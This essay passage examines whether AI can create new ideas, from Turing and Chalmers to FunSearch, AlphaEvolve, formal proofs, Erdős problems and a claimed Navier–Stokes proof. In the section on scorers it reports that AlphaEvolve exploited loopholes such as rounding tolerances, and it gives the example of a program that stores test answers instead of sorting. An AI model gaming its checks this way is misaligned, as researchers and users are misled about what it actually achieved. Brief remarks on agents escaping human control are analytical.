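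He also questioned the contrast with people, writing that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow from a seed planted by a teacher or come from following well-known general principles. In Boden's terms, work that grows out of teaching can still be historically new, so the results of a machine that learned everything from people may be new to humanity.

Turing answered the claim that machines never surprise anyone by saying that they often surprised him, usually because he had calculated carelessly. He thought the claim rested on the mistaken assumption that whoever knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. Someone can know the axioms of arithmetic for a lifetime without knowing whether a given conjecture follows from them. A machine that works out consequences by rule can therefore find something that nobody knew. This is a very good reply for theorems, but a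 weaker one for new scientific theories, which do not simply follow from what people already accept.

Surprise alone is weak evidence of an idea, as another of Turing's examples shows. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its next reply from the earlier ones. The program could keep surprising people without having an idea. Turing himself used it to argue that people can fail to find the laws behind a system's behaviour even when such laws exist.

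Turing's last reply was that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant" of what goes on inside it, so the machine can do things that nobody knew how to tell it to do. That describes today's language models well. Turing then compared minds to atomic piles. In a small pile, a neutron from outside sets off a disturbance that dies away, while in a large enough pile the disturbance keeps growing. He thought most human minds respond to an idea with less than one idea on average, but a few turn it into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could do the same, and did not claim to know. The research agents that Raileanu describes sound like small piles, because they improve quickly and then stall.

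### The possibility argument

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist, now runs Safe Superintelligence. In a June 2025 graduation speech at the University of Toronto, excerpted in Shimabukuro (2025), he stated an argument that other builders mostly leave implicit. "The brain is a biological computer," he told the students, and he asked why a digital computer could not do the same things. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life*, this was his "one sentence summary" of why AI will match people at everything.

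The summary compresses an argument with three premises:

1. The brain is a physical system.
2. A computer could reproduce whatever it is in the brain's working that lets people do what they do.
3. Nothing known stops a computer's performance at the human level.

If all three are true, there is no known obstacle to computers that outdo people at every cognitive task. The philosopher David Chalmers developed a careful version of this argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He distinguishes AI at the level of an average human, AI more intelligent than any human, and superintelligence, which he defines as being as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse.

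Chalmers supports the first premise with biology. Every organ seems to consist of parts that behave and interact according to laws, and he sees no reason to exempt the brain. Rejecting the premise would require something like Descartes's view that a nonphysical mind acts on the brain. Chalmers has some sympathy with the idea that consciousness is not physical, but he sees little evidence that it affects behaviour in a way no machine could copy. He does not regard the matter as entirely settled.

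The second premise depends on simulation. If a computer can simulate small-scale physics as closely as anyone likes, it can simulate a brain, and a close enough simulation will behave roughly as the person would. Turing used the differential analyser, a machine that solved equations with continuous quantities, to argue that the match need not be exact. A digital computer could not predict exactly what the analyser would print for π, but it could choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and an interrogator would have great difficulty telling the two apart.

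The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers messages in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the characters. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Chalmers disagrees, but notes that the possibility argument does not depend on who is right, because its proponents can measure intelligence entirely by behaviour. For example, a cure designed by a machine could work even if the machine did not understand the disease.

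Chalmers has another argument for human-level machines that does not depend on simulating a brain. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. He concedes that a critic could reply that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complex to repeat. This objection is stronger than it looks, because people could only find themselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved, however rare such planets are. We therefore can't infer much about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve from the fact that it evolved here.

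In support of the third premise, Chalmers argues that people can usually improve a method once it works, for example by training a learning system for longer. Some methods can't be extended this way. Getting better at sex does not give people more intelligent children, and beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. But many copies could run at once, on faster hardware. Anyone who denies that machines could pass the human level has to think either that people are already about as intelligent as anything can be, or that they can build minds as good as their own but no better. Chalmers finds neither very plausible, and both are already false for chess and Go, which programs play better than people do.

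The step from somewhat superhuman to vastly superhuman is less secure. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at designing machines, so it would design a better machine, which would design a better one still. Chalmers points out that this assumes each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligence. If every generation improves on the last by 10%, the 49th improvement takes the total past 100 times the starting level. In his example of diminishing returns, the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, and the total levels off about 21% above the starting level. That could still be enough to surpass people, but it would not produce superintelligence.

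Chalmers also shows how to make the argument without assuming that intelligence is a single quantity. His version relies on one capacity that helps to increase itself, such as programming ability, and another that people care about and that rises with the first. That link has to be established separately for each capacity people care about, and he finds it more plausible for doing science than for being happy. This leaves a gap in arguments about every domain, because a machine could become very good at improving software without getting any better at comforting a frightened patient.

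### No date, cost or method

Someone could accept all three premises and still expect nothing to come of them for 500 years. Chalmers says that human-level AI will arrive "before long", which he stipulates means "within centuries". In 2010, he personally estimated that it would be surprising within three decades but more likely than not by 2100. Neither estimate follows from the premises. Prinz (2013), in a commentary, took the argument to imply that superintelligence would not arrive in the lifetime of anyone then alive, but "within centuries" is an outer limit and does not rule out an earlier arrival. Sutskever suggested three, five or perhaps ten years, which does not follow from the brain being a biological computer either.

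The argument also does not show which method would work. Chalmers considers copying a brain, evolving programs, writing a program by hand, and machine learning. He rules out none of them, although he doubts that writing one by hand will work. In 2010 he thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. A system that is possible in principle could also require impractical resources. For example, a computer might be able to simulate a brain particle by particle but need more electricity than the world generates.

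In 1950, Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with storage for around a billion binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. In a separate estimate, he calculated that sixty people working at his own speed of a thousand digits of program a day could write the program in fifty years. He preferred to write a simpler program, like a child's mind, and educate it. No program met his standard by 2000, but language models have met it since, with far more storage than he allowed.

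Turing had also tried teaching a machine with rewards and punishments. He noted that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Silver's superlearner would also observe the results of its actions, which gives it much more to learn from than rewards alone. The possibility argument does not establish whether that is enough for his method to work.

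### Gödel and the mathematician

Some philosophers and scientists think the argument fails even in principle. The best-known attempt to show this uses a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem covers any formal system F (a set of axioms and rules that a machine can apply) that is consistent and strong enough for arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct, for each such system, a sentence G(F) that is true but that F cannot prove. In effect, G(F) is the statement that F contains no proof of G(F).

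J. R. Lucas, an Oxford philosopher, argued in 1959 that no machine can therefore be an accurate model of a mathematician. A machine that produces theorems corresponds to some system F. The machine can't prove G(F), but the mathematician can see that it is true, so the mathematician is not that machine. Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, later developed another version. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes its steps from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, and they run roughly as follows:

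1. Suppose that F captures all my powers of reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, so F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F.
3. I therefore know that G(F′) is true.
4. But F′ cannot prove G(F′), so I can see something that F′ cannot, and the supposition was false.

The weak point is the claim to know that one's own reasoning is sound. The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that a mathematician can establish only that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and F can prove that too. To show that G(F) is true, the mathematician would have to know that F is consistent, and a system that captured everything a human mind can do would be far too complicated for anyone to be sure. Experts have been wrong about even simple systems. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from a few axioms, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him with a contradiction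 that followed from them.

Rucker (2020), a mathematician and computer scientist, considers Putnam's counterargument the best and finds Lucas's replies to such objections "genial if unconvincing". Wright (1995), however, argues in *Intuitionists Are Not (Turing) Machines* that Putnam's objection can be met, at least by an intuitionist, who thinks that mathematical truth consists in what people can prove. He also thinks that another influential objection, from Paul Benacerraf, is misconceived. Philosophers still disagree, though Gödel himself did not think his theorems alone ruled out a mechanical mind.

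AI researchers have less reason than philosophers to worry about the objection from Gödel's theorem. Turing noted that people often give wrong answers too, and that outwitting one machine does not mean outwitting every machine, because another may be able to prove the sentence that the first cannot. Chalmers adds that AI need not run on an ordinary computer. Penrose thinks that the brain uses quantum processes that no computer can simulate, but he accepts that they are physical. If he is right, AI companies would need different hardware from what they use now, but engineers might one day build a device that uses those processes too.

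### Learning that would take too long

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a different objection in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*. They accept that a human-like program might exist, but claim to have proved that nobody can find it from data in any reasonable time.

They imagine an engineer who has examples of what people do in various situations and wants a program that behaves similarly. Write B for the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ for those that a person might choose in situation s, and n for the length of the situation's description. A program that picks behaviours at random will choose a human-like one with probability |Bₛ|/|B|. The engineer's program only has to do slightly better:

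probability of a human-like choice ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The margin ε(n) can shrink as situations get longer, provided that it eventually stays above 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. With d = 3 and situations a thousand symbols long, a margin of one in a billion would be enough. The method for finding the program is also allowed to fail most of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues nevertheless prove, on standard assumptions about computation, that no practical method can find such a program in general. They show that such a method could also distinguish data that a short program predicts perfectly from data that no short program predicts better than chance, a problem that computer scientists already regard as intractable. They conclude that any AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys" of human cognition.

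Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024). He argues that the proof unjustifiably assumes that the data can pair situations and behaviours arbitrarily, when human behaviour is not arbitrary. To repair the proof, one would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for the kinds of pattern that a particular learning system learns easily. Neerlandistiek (2024), reporting on a talk by van Rooij, similarly qualifies the theorem, saying that learning a model of human cognition is this hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models".

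The qualification matters a great deal. Fitting a network of three artificial neurons to arbitrary data is also intractable in general, yet engineers train networks with billions of connections every day, because real data have structure that these networks can exploit. Van Rooij and colleagues have shown that success at imitating people would depend on such structure, and nobody has shown that the structure is missing. Their theorem also concerns only systems that learn to behave like people, so it does not apply to a program that finds proofs in its own way, or to Silver's superlearner, which would never see a human example.

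### Good students and bad evidence

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, accepts that AI will become very capable but doubts that current methods will produce scientific revolutions. In *The Einstein AI model*, he responds to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who predicted that AI could compress a century of discoveries into five to ten years. Wolf expects "a country of yes-men on servers" if current trends continue.

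Wolf argues from his own experience. He was an excellent student who could guess what his teachers would ask, but as a doctoral student he was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher. He could answer questions but not think of good new ones, and he found it hard to doubt what he had learned. He thinks language models are in the same position. They do what he calls "manifold filling", filling in the gaps between things people already know, and developers test them on hard questions with known answers, the kind of exam he did well on. Copernicus, by contrast, contradicted nearly everything he had been taught. Wolf told Fortune (2025) that great discoveries are rarely the most likely result but usually the most interesting one.

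His historical evidence is mixed. He mentions that Einstein failed his first entrance exam for the university in Zurich, but Einstein was about two years younger than most candidates and did very well in mathematics and physics. CRISPR is a better example. Biologists had known about these stretches of bacterial DNA for 25 years before Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using the bacterial system to edit genes. The missing step was seeing that something familiar could have a quite different use.

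Wolf also claimed in 2025 that language models had not generated any new knowledge by connecting previously unrelated facts. The more recent solutions to open mathematical problems make that hard to defend. They do not refute his main claim, because he had already predicted that AI would soon find proofs more elegant than any by the best mathematicians, and said that these would not count as paradigm shifts. He treats Move 37 the same way, as a straight-A answer to a question set by the rules of Go. To produce a paradigm shift, a machine would have to invent something like Go itself, as Hassabis also asks, or connect separate fields to open up a new area of mathematics.

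This standard is demanding. Wolf estimates that paradigm shifts happen once or twice a year, so nearly all human scientists fail to meet it. A machine that never met it could still surpass almost every scientist at almost everything they do. But it would not surpass humans in every domain, because it would fall short in the one Wolf thinks matters most. He doesn't say the gap is permanent. He wants developers to reward models for challenging their training data and for asking questions that open new lines of research, and he suggests testing them on a discovery they haven't seen, much as Hassabis does with relativity.

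In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, who study strategy and management, argue that AI learns by extracting probabilities from past data, whereas people can form a theory that the existing data do not support and then act to produce new data. Their main example is powered flight. Around 1900 many experts thought the evidence was against it, and a model trained on their writing would presumably have agreed. The Wright brothers believed it was possible, divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and ran experiments on each.

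This describes well how the Wrights worked, and it is a good reason not to expect much from a model that only summarises opinion. But it is less clear that this way of working separates people from machines. An agent that can run experiments can also produce data that nobody had before, which is what Silver and Sutton want it to do. The Wrights are also a selected example, since plenty of inventors believed in perpetual motion machines against the evidence and were wrong. The Wrights had judgement about which unlikely idea to pursue. Nobody has proved that a machine could not learn that judgement, but nobody has shown how to train it either, which is the same problem of a missing reward that troubles Raileanu.

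### Creative output and creative process

Even if a machine met Wolf's standard, not everyone would consider it creative. In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Giorgio Franceschelli and Mirco Musolesi distinguish two ways of judging creativity. The functionalist approach is based only on whether the output is new, surprising and valuable, while the ontological approach is based on how the output came about and who or what produced it. They suggest that nature is creative in the functionalist sense because people find its shells and landscapes new, surprising and valuable, even though nature doesn't intend to make them.

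Franceschelli and Musolesi think that current AI agents already have some functionalist creativity, but find three things missing on the ontological side. Agents work on problems that people give them and have no interest of their own in the task. Their experiences do not lastingly change the underlying language model. They also follow a routine they cannot refuse, without intending anything. Franceschelli and Musolesi connect all three to the absence of consciousness. They write that, on stricter philosophical definitions, intelligence may be enough to do something creative, but being creative also requires sentience.

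Proponents of feasibility set this ontological question aside. Turing did so openly in his reply to Geoffrey Jefferson, a professor who said that a machine would not equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing answered that nobody can check another person's feelings either, and that examiners question students to find out whether they understand something. He granted that consciousness is mysterious but thought we could ask what machines can do without solving the mystery first.

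The two questions are partly linked, however. A researcher who remembers last year's failures will probably have better ideas this year, and one who finds a problem fascinating will work on it for longer. If so, some of the gaps Franceschelli and Musolesi identify may also limit what agents can produce. Silver, Sutton and Raileanu are trying to build systems with the useful parts of memory and curiosity, whether or not those systems feel anything.

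Franceschelli and Musolesi also argue that agents' output can combine and extend what people know but cannot yet transform a field. They reason that the language model inside each agent predicts what humans would be likely to write and so inherits human limits. They consider even GPT-5.2's derivation of a new formula in theoretical physics an extension. They may well be right about the output, but their reasoning is weak. A model can assign some probability to a sentence that nobody has ever written, and reinforcement learning can raise that probability if the sentence leads to success. Franceschelli and Musolesi themselves make an exception for models that further training has pushed away from human habits, and the leading companies now train their models this way.

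### Ten questions for artificial scientists

Setting philosophy aside works best when people agree on what counts as success. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in April 2025 that leading scientists were getting "legitimately good and useful novel ideas" from its new models. RAND's commentary on that claim, *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025), gives reasons to doubt that anything a model does will soon settle it, because correct new results are easy to produce by chaining a few known facts, and what researchers find interesting depends partly on fashion and taste. When scientists work through ideas with a model, it is also hard to tell afterwards who deserves credit.

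Mario Krenn, a physicist who uses AI to design experiments, and Heather Champion, a philosopher, think this is a problem for engineers too. *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) poses ten questions. Seven ask what understanding, motivation, curiosity, surprise, interest, creativity and novelty would amount to in a machine. The other three ask how machines could teach people what the machines discover, whether machines could work out better rules for doing science, and what role humans would have left.

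They illustrate the question about understanding with an imaginary oracle that correctly predicts the result of every particle physics experiment and the products of every chemical reaction. It would revolutionise technology, but scientists would still want to know why its predictions came true. Something similar has already happened to Krenn, who worked with two colleagues to design more than a dozen gravitational-wave detectors using AI. In theory, these detectors should be more sensitive than human designs. The team could check the designs by calculation, but after half a year of analysis it still did not understand the overall idea behind them. The designs are a success if judged by their calculated performance, but it is much less clear whether anybody has discovered a new principle of detector design.

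Krenn's own software is his best evidence that philosophy can help. Around 2019 he and his colleagues wanted AI to improve their understanding of physics, but realised they could not say what understanding was. They adopted the philosopher Henk de Regt's criterion that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without calculating them exactly. The team then wrote Theseus, a program that represents quantum experiments as simple graphs and removes every unnecessary part. The physicists could usually see at once how its designs worked, and they could apply the same idea to other experiments.

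The answer to the question about surprise can depend on how surprise is defined. Computer scientists have two standard measures. Shannon's surprisal is −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability that the observer gave to the observation x. Bayesian surprise is the distance between the observer's beliefs before and after seeing x. Suppose that someone who is certain a coin is fair tosses it twenty times. Whatever sequence comes up has a surprisal of 20 bits, because it had about one chance in a million, but its Bayesian surprise is zero, because the observer has learned nothing about the coin. If the observer had thought it equally likely that the coin had two heads, five heads in a row would raise that belief to 97%, a Bayesian surprise of about 0.8 bits. An artificial scientist that maximised surprisal might keep tossing a coin it knew to be fair, whereas one that maximised Bayesian surprise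 would look for experiments that could change its beliefs. Krenn and Champion doubt that either measure captures what scientists feel.

Krenn and Champion accept feasibility as a goal. They want definitions that a computer can calculate and maximise, and think some rough ones already work. In 2013 IBM's Chef Watson project scored recipes for novelty, using Bayesian surprise, and for pleasantness, using data on flavours. It found many recipes that professional chefs rated as both new and good, though no one had settled what creativity is. But science has no agreed counterpart to pleasantness. Experienced scientists have rated more than four thousand AI-generated research ideas for Krenn's group, which still cannot explain what makes an idea interesting.

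### Whether to build it

Even if a machine is feasible, people might be wrong to build it. Chalmers predicts superintelligence only in the absence of what he calls defeaters, which include disasters and a decision by people not to go ahead. Sutskever told his audience in Toronto that AI would affect their lives whether they liked it or not. He may be right, but that is a prediction about what companies and governments will do, and it does not follow from any fact about brains.

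Turing gave little attention to the worry that thinking machines would have dreadful consequences. He suggested that people who hoped for this reason that such machines were impossible needed consolation rather than a refutation. This is a fair reply to an argument for impossibility, because a dreadful thing can still be possible. It does not answer someone who agrees that the machines are possible and wants to stop people from building them.

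Franceschelli and Musolesi favour building agents with more creative output, which could give human researchers and artists something new to work with. They are much more wary of giving agents interests of their own, since an agent that chose problems for its own enjoyment might choose useless ones or escape human control. Krenn and Champion want artificial scientists but worry that one might accidentally produce a dangerous new idea, such as an easily made biological weapon or a way to break modern encryption.

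## New results in mathematics and algorithms that can be checked

AI's clearest claims to discovery come from mathematics and algorithm design, which have unusually good ways to check results. Scientists disagree about what makes an idea interesting, but they usually agree on whether a proof is valid, and a computer can often check it. Such checks can establish that a machine's result is correct, but not that it is new or contains a new concept.

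### Evolving a program

One way to use a verifier is to have a language model write programs, then keep those the verifier scores highly. Google DeepMind described such a system, FunSearch, in December 2023. One of its test problems used a grid of points with eight coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of these points with no three in a line (lines wrap round the edges of the grid), and mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be. The grid has 6,561 points, so no computer could try every collection.

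FunSearch works as follows:

1. A person writes a scorer and a simple starting program. For cap sets, the program gives every point a priority. Fixed code then goes through the points in that order and adds each one that does not complete a line. The score is the number of points in the finished set.
2. The system shows the language model two earlier programs that scored well and asks for a better version.
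3. It runs the new program and scores the result, discarding any program that crashes, takes too long or produces an invalid set.
4. It stores the survivors in a database and draws on the best of them for the next request. The database holds several separate populations, so that one early success does not crowd out every other approach.

The system repeats the last three steps, often about a million times. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, when the previous record was 496. The record is easy to check. Any two points determine the third on their line, so a computer only has to go through 130,816 pairs and confirm that the third point is never in the set. Most of the model's suggestions were useless, but rejecting them took almost no computation. All the progress accumulated in the database, and the model did not learn from the search.

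AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses stronger models and can edit whole programs instead of one short function. DeepMind tried it on more than fifty mathematical problems and reported that it matched the best known result in about 75% of them and beat it in about 20%. In eleven dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 equal spheres so that they all touch a central one; the previous record was 592.

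### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of individual numbers. Matrices are tables of numbers that computers multiply constantly in graphics and machine learning. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications for two 4 by 4 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 by 4 matrix is a 2 by 2 arrangement of 2 by 2 blocks, so applying his method to the blocks and again within them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, one more than AlphaEvolve's method.

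Any such method multiplies weighted sums of entries from the first matrix by weighted sums of entries from the second. Each entry of the answer is then a weighted sum of these products. To check the weights, a reader can expand the products and confirm that all 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 coefficients match the definition of matrix multiplication exactly. AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searched for the weights.

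Saving one multiplication matters more for large matrices, since the 16 entries can themselves be matrices. Write T(n) for the number of steps needed to multiply two n by n matrices. The new method gives

T(n) = 48 T(n/4) + cn²

where the last term covers the additions. T(n) then grows like n raised to the power log 48 / log 4, or about 2.792. Strassen's exponent is log 49 / log 4, about 2.807. For matrices with 4,096 rows, the new method applies six times over and needs about 12% fewer multiplications. Extra additions and the movement of data could easily use up that saving on a real computer. Theorists also know methods with exponents below 2.38, though these pay off only for matrices of absurd size.

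DeepMind called the result the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm "in this setting" for 56 years, a qualification that matters because Abraham Waksman had published a method with 46 multiplications in 1970. Waksman's method assumes that a × b equals b × a, which does not generally hold for matrices, so it cannot be applied recursively. DeepMind's earlier system AlphaTensor had reached 47 in 2022, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. In June 2025, a month after DeepMind's announcement, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic published a method with 48 multiplications that needs no complex numbers and works wherever division by two is possible. AlphaEvolve's method was still a net-new idea by the definition used here, but a narrower one than the comparison with Strassen suggests.

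### What a scorer can miss

This kind of search needs a scorer that gives credit for partial success. A cap set of 500 points scores higher than one of 400, so the search can build on the larger one. An argument with one invalid step may be nearly right or worthless, and a checker that rejects both can't distinguish them. Nobody has a scorer for questions such as which new definition would be most fruitful, which is Raileanu's problem of the missing reward.

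A bad scorer can be worse than none because the search may exploit its flaws. If the scorer times a sorting program on ten fixed lists, the search may produce a program that stores the ten answers instead of sorting. Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in 2025 and found that it readily exploited loopholes in their scorers. Rounding is a common loophole, because a scorer that allows for small errors will accept an arrangement that breaks the rules slightly. DeepMind avoided this with the 593 spheres by giving their positions in whole numbers, so anyone can check them exactly.

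### Searching for a proof

A construction such as a cap set can be checked directly, but most theorems need a proof. A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, whose checker accepts it only if every step follows from the ones before. A machine can build one by search. Suppose the goal is to show that the first n odd numbers add up to n². The system proposes a step, such as induction, and Lean replaces the goal with two smaller ones. The first is to show that the sum is 0 when n is 0. The second is to show that adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, turns n² into (n + 1)², which is simple algebra. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

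A harder theorem allows a huge number of possible steps at each point, so a neural network picks out promising ones and a search program explores where they lead, much as AlphaGo explored moves. AlphaProof learned to do this through reinforcement learning. For very hard problems, it also generated many variations and trained on those. After people translated the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad into Lean, AlphaProof proved three of them, including one that only five human contestants solved. General language models can now write Lean code too, and correct it when the checker reports an error.

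The checker guarantees only the statement in the code, which may not be the one people care about. The Star's *Does AI create new ideas, or just repeat old ones?* describes an unsolved question of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. It asks whether, for every whole number n from 2 upwards, there are positive whole numbers x, y and z with

4/n = 1/x + 1/y + 1/z

A careless translator might write this in Lean with whole-number division, which rounds down. Then 1/2 is 0, and so is 4/n for every n above 4. Setting x, y and z to 2 gives 0 = 0 + 0 + 0, and the cases n = 2, 3 and 4 are just as easy. Lean would accept a proof of a few lines for a statement that looks exactly like the open problem. Somebody who knows both Lean and the mathematics therefore has to read the statement and every definition it depends on, which is usually far less work than reading the proof.

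### Problems that were not open

Checking a proof does not show whether it is new, even when the statement is right. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs the website that listed them as open. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, he replied that "open" on his site means only that he does not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions he had missed.

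Weil deleted the post. Bloom still thought the search was useful, and told The Star that one of the papers was in German and he would never have found it on his own. No one could have caught Weil's mistake from the mathematics alone, without knowing the literature.

In January 2026, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two mathematicians in Britain, used OpenAI's technology to solve an Erdős problem that really did seem to be open. They redirected the model when its proof went wrong, then checked the solution with Aristotle, a formal prover built by the start-up Harmonic. Harmonic announced that Aristotle had solved the problem in collaboration with GPT-5.2 Pro. Tao, a UCLA professor who won the Fields Medal, mathematics' best-known prize, pointed out that the solution used widely known methods and was not very different from earlier human work. He added that mathematicians had agreed on how to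 interpret the problem only in the previous month or so, which might explain why nobody had solved it. Bloom said that if a graduate student had shown him the solution, he would have suggested submitting it to a journal.

Bloom and Tao can both be right, since a publishable result need not use new methods. Google DeepMind found the same pattern when it ran Aletheia, a system based on its Gemini models, on 700 Erdős problems marked as open. In a paper released that month, DeepMind reported that human experts had graded 200 of the system's candidate answers and found 137 fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were technically correct but did not answer the question Erdős meant. Of the remaining 13, eight had already been solved in the literature and five seemed to be new. DeepMind's researchers concluded that such problems had often stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard.

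Five out of 700 is also much less impressive than five alone. For its FrontierMath Erdős set, Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, chose 68 open problems and fixed the budget in advance.

### Navier–Stokes

Nobody could call OpenAI's next target obscure. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity, and f is any outside force, such as stirring. The second equation means the fluid cannot be compressed. Mathematicians have wanted to know since the 1930s whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which they call a blowup. Real water would never do this, so a blowup would mean the equations had stopped describing it.

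In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven problems, including this one. The problem's official statement gives four ways to win the prize, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Two are to prove that flows stay smooth, and the other two are to show that they can break down. The breakdown versions allow an outside force to act on the fluid.

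OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September 2026 that an unreleased system had proved that a blowup can happen. The construction starts with a fluid at rest and pushes it with a carefully designed force. About 10,000 agents reached the proof in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI had just released, then took 17 hours to write and check a Lean version. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) put the cost at roughly $6–10 million at OpenAI's prices, while *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) repeats the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's estimate of about $22 million. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) judged that the proof, if it survives further scrutiny, is by a significant margin the most important one an AI model has produced.

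OpenAI began the effort after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. The rumours traced back to Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had worked on related equations for nearly a year with AI models from both companies. The night before OpenAI's announcement, they published a blowup for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* reports that they had built on an approach pioneered by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) reports that Buckmaster learned OpenAI's approach was similar and asked whether its model had had access to drafts the pair kept in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work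 before it was public, or that Buckmaster's prompts influenced the system.

If that is true, OpenAI's system worked out the details of its proof itself. It still had an advantage over earlier researchers, because a rumour that a problem has been solved is a good reason to spend millions of dollars on it.

### One theorem, two proofs

The Lean code compiled as expected, and Gómez-Serrano, of Brown University, told NPR that mathematicians seemed to agree that the proof was correct. People had much more difficulty with the accompanying 166-page paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) then showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the paper and the code do not contain the same proof.

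The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). In one small example, GPT-6 Astra was given a false proof of this, which factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and was asked to put that argument into Lean. The model returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, so the successful check did not show that the original argument was correct.

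Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. One step in the paper bounds the size of a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the corresponding Lean theorem needs m + 5. The paper's claim is therefore slightly stronger than what the code proves. The paper and the code also bound the effect of pressure in different forms and by different arguments. They claim only that the Lean check does not guarantee that the paper is right, not that the paper is wrong.

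They also prove that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities of ordinary mathematical prose in every case. This rules out a perfect general translator, but a specialist can still compare one paper with its code. Anders Hansen himself thinks the code contains a real solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

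As of early December 2026, software has checked the proof in the code, and outside mathematicians have confirmed that the code compiles. The written proof has not had a comparable check. The Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" but that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Its rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to be generally accepted by mathematicians. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, citing BBC News, says that people have not yet verified the solution as confidently as a more recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

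OpenAI's theorem also leaves open whether a blowup can happen without an outside force. Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper on 20 November claiming that it can. One step depends on numerical data that they did not release with the paper, so nobody else could check the whole argument at that point.

### Seven hundred and twenty-two manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important conjecture about which problems computers cannot solve, even approximately, in a reasonable time. The average result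 took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service.

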